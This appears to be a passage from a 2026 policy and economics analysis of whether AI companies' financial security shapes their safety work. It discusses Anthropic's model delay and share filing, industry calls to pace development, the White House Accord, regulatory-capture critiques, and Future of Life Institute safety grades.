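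The delay came 11 days after Anthropic's record share offering. A company with more cash and a longer expected life can wait more easily, as the short-horizon argument predicts. But Anthropic had also promised to set an example, regulators were watching after accidents over the summer, and Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. With so many changes in a few months, we can't tell how much the money contributed to the delay.

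### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, as wanting a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

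Employees have a different time horizon from their employer. If a rival displaces the company, they can work for the rival, and they would suffer in a shared catastrophe whoever caused it. Drake Thomas, a signatory from Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent. Employees' concern about catastrophe doesn't weaken when turnover rises, but it affects safety investment only if they can influence what the company does.

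Employees can influence AI companies' practices by choosing where to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down. Amodei writes that other companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. If this happens as often as Amodei believes, developers soon gain a recruiting advantage from work whose main benefit is years away. But job candidates have to be able to see the practice, and Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic another reason to stay ahead.

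Executives joined the calls in September. Amodei proposed a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could also let each developer see sooner whether a rival is speeding up, and Fudenberg and Koh found that this makes restraint easier to sustain.

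Altman and Musk responded favourably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic because of its race with OpenAI. According to the website The State of AI, Coxon thought safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

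People who favour a slowdown disagree about what one company can achieve. The policy researcher Samuel Hammond thinks the companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that all slow down but none wants to slow down alone. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks the danger is already great enough that a company should stop for its own sake, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. Either position can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, depending on how dangerous racing is. Agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, so Hammond and Amodei both want government help.

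On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it morally binding. The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

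The accord is voluntary, and in Gan's model a voluntary promise fails because each company gains by breaking it. The accord might still help if the auditors make cheating visible. But it doesn't cover newcomers that haven't signed, and no Chinese developer signed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

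In November Amodei proposed binding rules that would require American developers to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The rules would also limit how fast developers could use AI to build better AI, making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Such a law would bind American newcomers as well as today's leaders, so a careful company would have less to fear from a careless one that entered later.

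### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that these proposals would protect the companies making them. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to serve their own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. In his September essay, Amodei promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

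A speed limit could help a leader keep its lead. If every developer has to wait 90 days between major models, a rival three months behind stays three months behind. Audits and embedded evaluators also take a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. But if the rules applied only to the most capable models, followers could catch up while the leader waited, as they do under the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

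A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself probably wouldn't take some of Amodei's positions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws and argues that complying with regulation shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Musk also supported the September call even though xAI trailed the leaders. But every large developer, including xAI, might gain from rules that kept out newcomers.

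Critics have a better case when they cite OpenAI's lobbying. The New York politician Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company that publicly calls for restraint but opposes laws that would enforce it may want credit for restraint without being bound to it. OpenAI might also object to having different rules in each state, but the accord it later signed is not legally binding anywhere.

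Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the proposals are too weak. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore need an international agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, has said that America can't pause because China won't.

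A self-interested slowdown could still improve safety. If it made the leading companies more confident of keeping their positions, then under the short-horizon argument they would invest more in research that takes a long time to produce benefits. But a protected company might keep the extra profit and do no more safety work than before, since most of the benefit of that work would still go to other people. Audits would matter more in that case, because customers would have fewer competitors to switch to.

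### What Anthropic told investors

A company can be sued for misleading investors, so its share-offering documents deserve more weight than its essays. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. But lawyers have reason to list every danger they can think of, so a long list doesn't show which risks affect the company's decisions.

Anthropic's filing presents competition as a reason to speed up. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it claims that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. In September, Amodei had written that this kind of development must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The filing is the clearest statement by an AI company that fear of losing its position pushes it towards work its own leader considers dangerous. It doesn't separate the fear of displacement from the race,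 because the speed of Anthropic's rivals threatens its position.

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other companies. So, at least for six weeks, the company acted more cautiously than its filing suggested.

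The filing also describes how limiting the use of its models could hurt Anthropic's business. The company had refused a condition that would have let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. Anthropic warned investors that, whatever the outcome, the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

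At the time, OpenAI had the leading model on Epoch AI's index. A company that cared only about profit and feared for its position would probably have accepted the government's terms. Anthropic may have expected its refusal to attract staff and customers, but the loss of federal business was immediate and the gain uncertain. The refusal is evidence against the premise that developers are careful only to the extent that it raises their profits.

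Customers can also object to measures meant to protect the public. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store data on their use of some models so it could watch for misuse. Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one reason for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. The company then introduced a system that monitors safety without storing the data, Axios reported in September. Commercial pressure seems to have led to a better safeguard here, though outsiders can't yet tell whether it catches as much misuse.

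Anthropic's finances look secure for now. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It differs from the indebted factories that cut safety because they lacked money. But it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on future computing, six times its cash. It needs fast growth to pay those bills, so losing its customers could put it out of business much sooner than its current wealth suggests.

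Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This implies that outside shareholders might make such decisions harder, which is consistent with research on managers who are about to sell shares. The delay may not have cost OpenAI much, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### Safety grades and expected lifespan

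If companies had poor safety mainly because they didn't expect to last long, those with other large businesses should do better on safety than those that depend on AI. Seven reviewers graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, using evidence up to 3 June. The table compares some of their grades with a rough indicator of how likely each company is to last.

| Company | Other large business to fall back on | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
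|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Yes | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | Yes, since merging with SpaceX in February 2026 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The five companies without another large business average 1.32, and the four with one average 1.21. If we count xAI as independent, which it was until February, the order reverses, with 1.21 for the independent companies and 1.40 for the others. Because the order depends on how we classify one company, this comparison is not evidence in either direction. Among the American companies, however, the two that depend most on AI score higher than Google and Meta, the opposite of what we would expect if the short-horizon argument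 were right.

The founders' aims are the most obvious explanation for the safety scores. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all said early on that very advanced AI could be dangerous, and those three companies have the highest scores. Anthropic's strong mission could hide a real effect of short expected tenure, because the company might score even higher if its future were secure. The comparison therefore rules out only the claim that expected tenure matters more than everything else.

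Size and regulation also complicate the comparison. Mistral and DeepSeek are much smaller than Google, and companies need staff to write safety frameworks and answer reviewers' questions. The Future of Life Institute attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, since none of them has published a safety framework. But Mistral is based in the European Union, where AI regulation is also relatively strict, and it came last.

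The index measures openness as well as safety, and ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey and have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less likely to reply, or companies may lose marks for not replying. Several of the reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and Mistral objects that the method penalises developers whose models anyone can download and adapt.

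Comparing grades within each company removes some of these problems, because a company's size and its founders' attitude affect all of its grades. If security encourages long-range work, a long-lived company should do relatively well on existential safety, which covers keeping future systems under control. Google DeepMind's grade falls from C for current harms to D for existential safety, while OpenAI's falls from C to D+. Meta's falls from D− to F. These companies' greater security doesn't seem to have made them relatively better at long-range work, although six of the nine received the lowest possible grade, which hides any differences among them.

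Changes over time would make a better test than a single set of grades. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 indexes, xAI gained a rich parent company and its overall grade fell from D to F. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars in November 2026, then delayed its next model and moved staff to safety work. Both companies became more financially secure within a year of each other, but their safety efforts appear to have moved in opposite directions.
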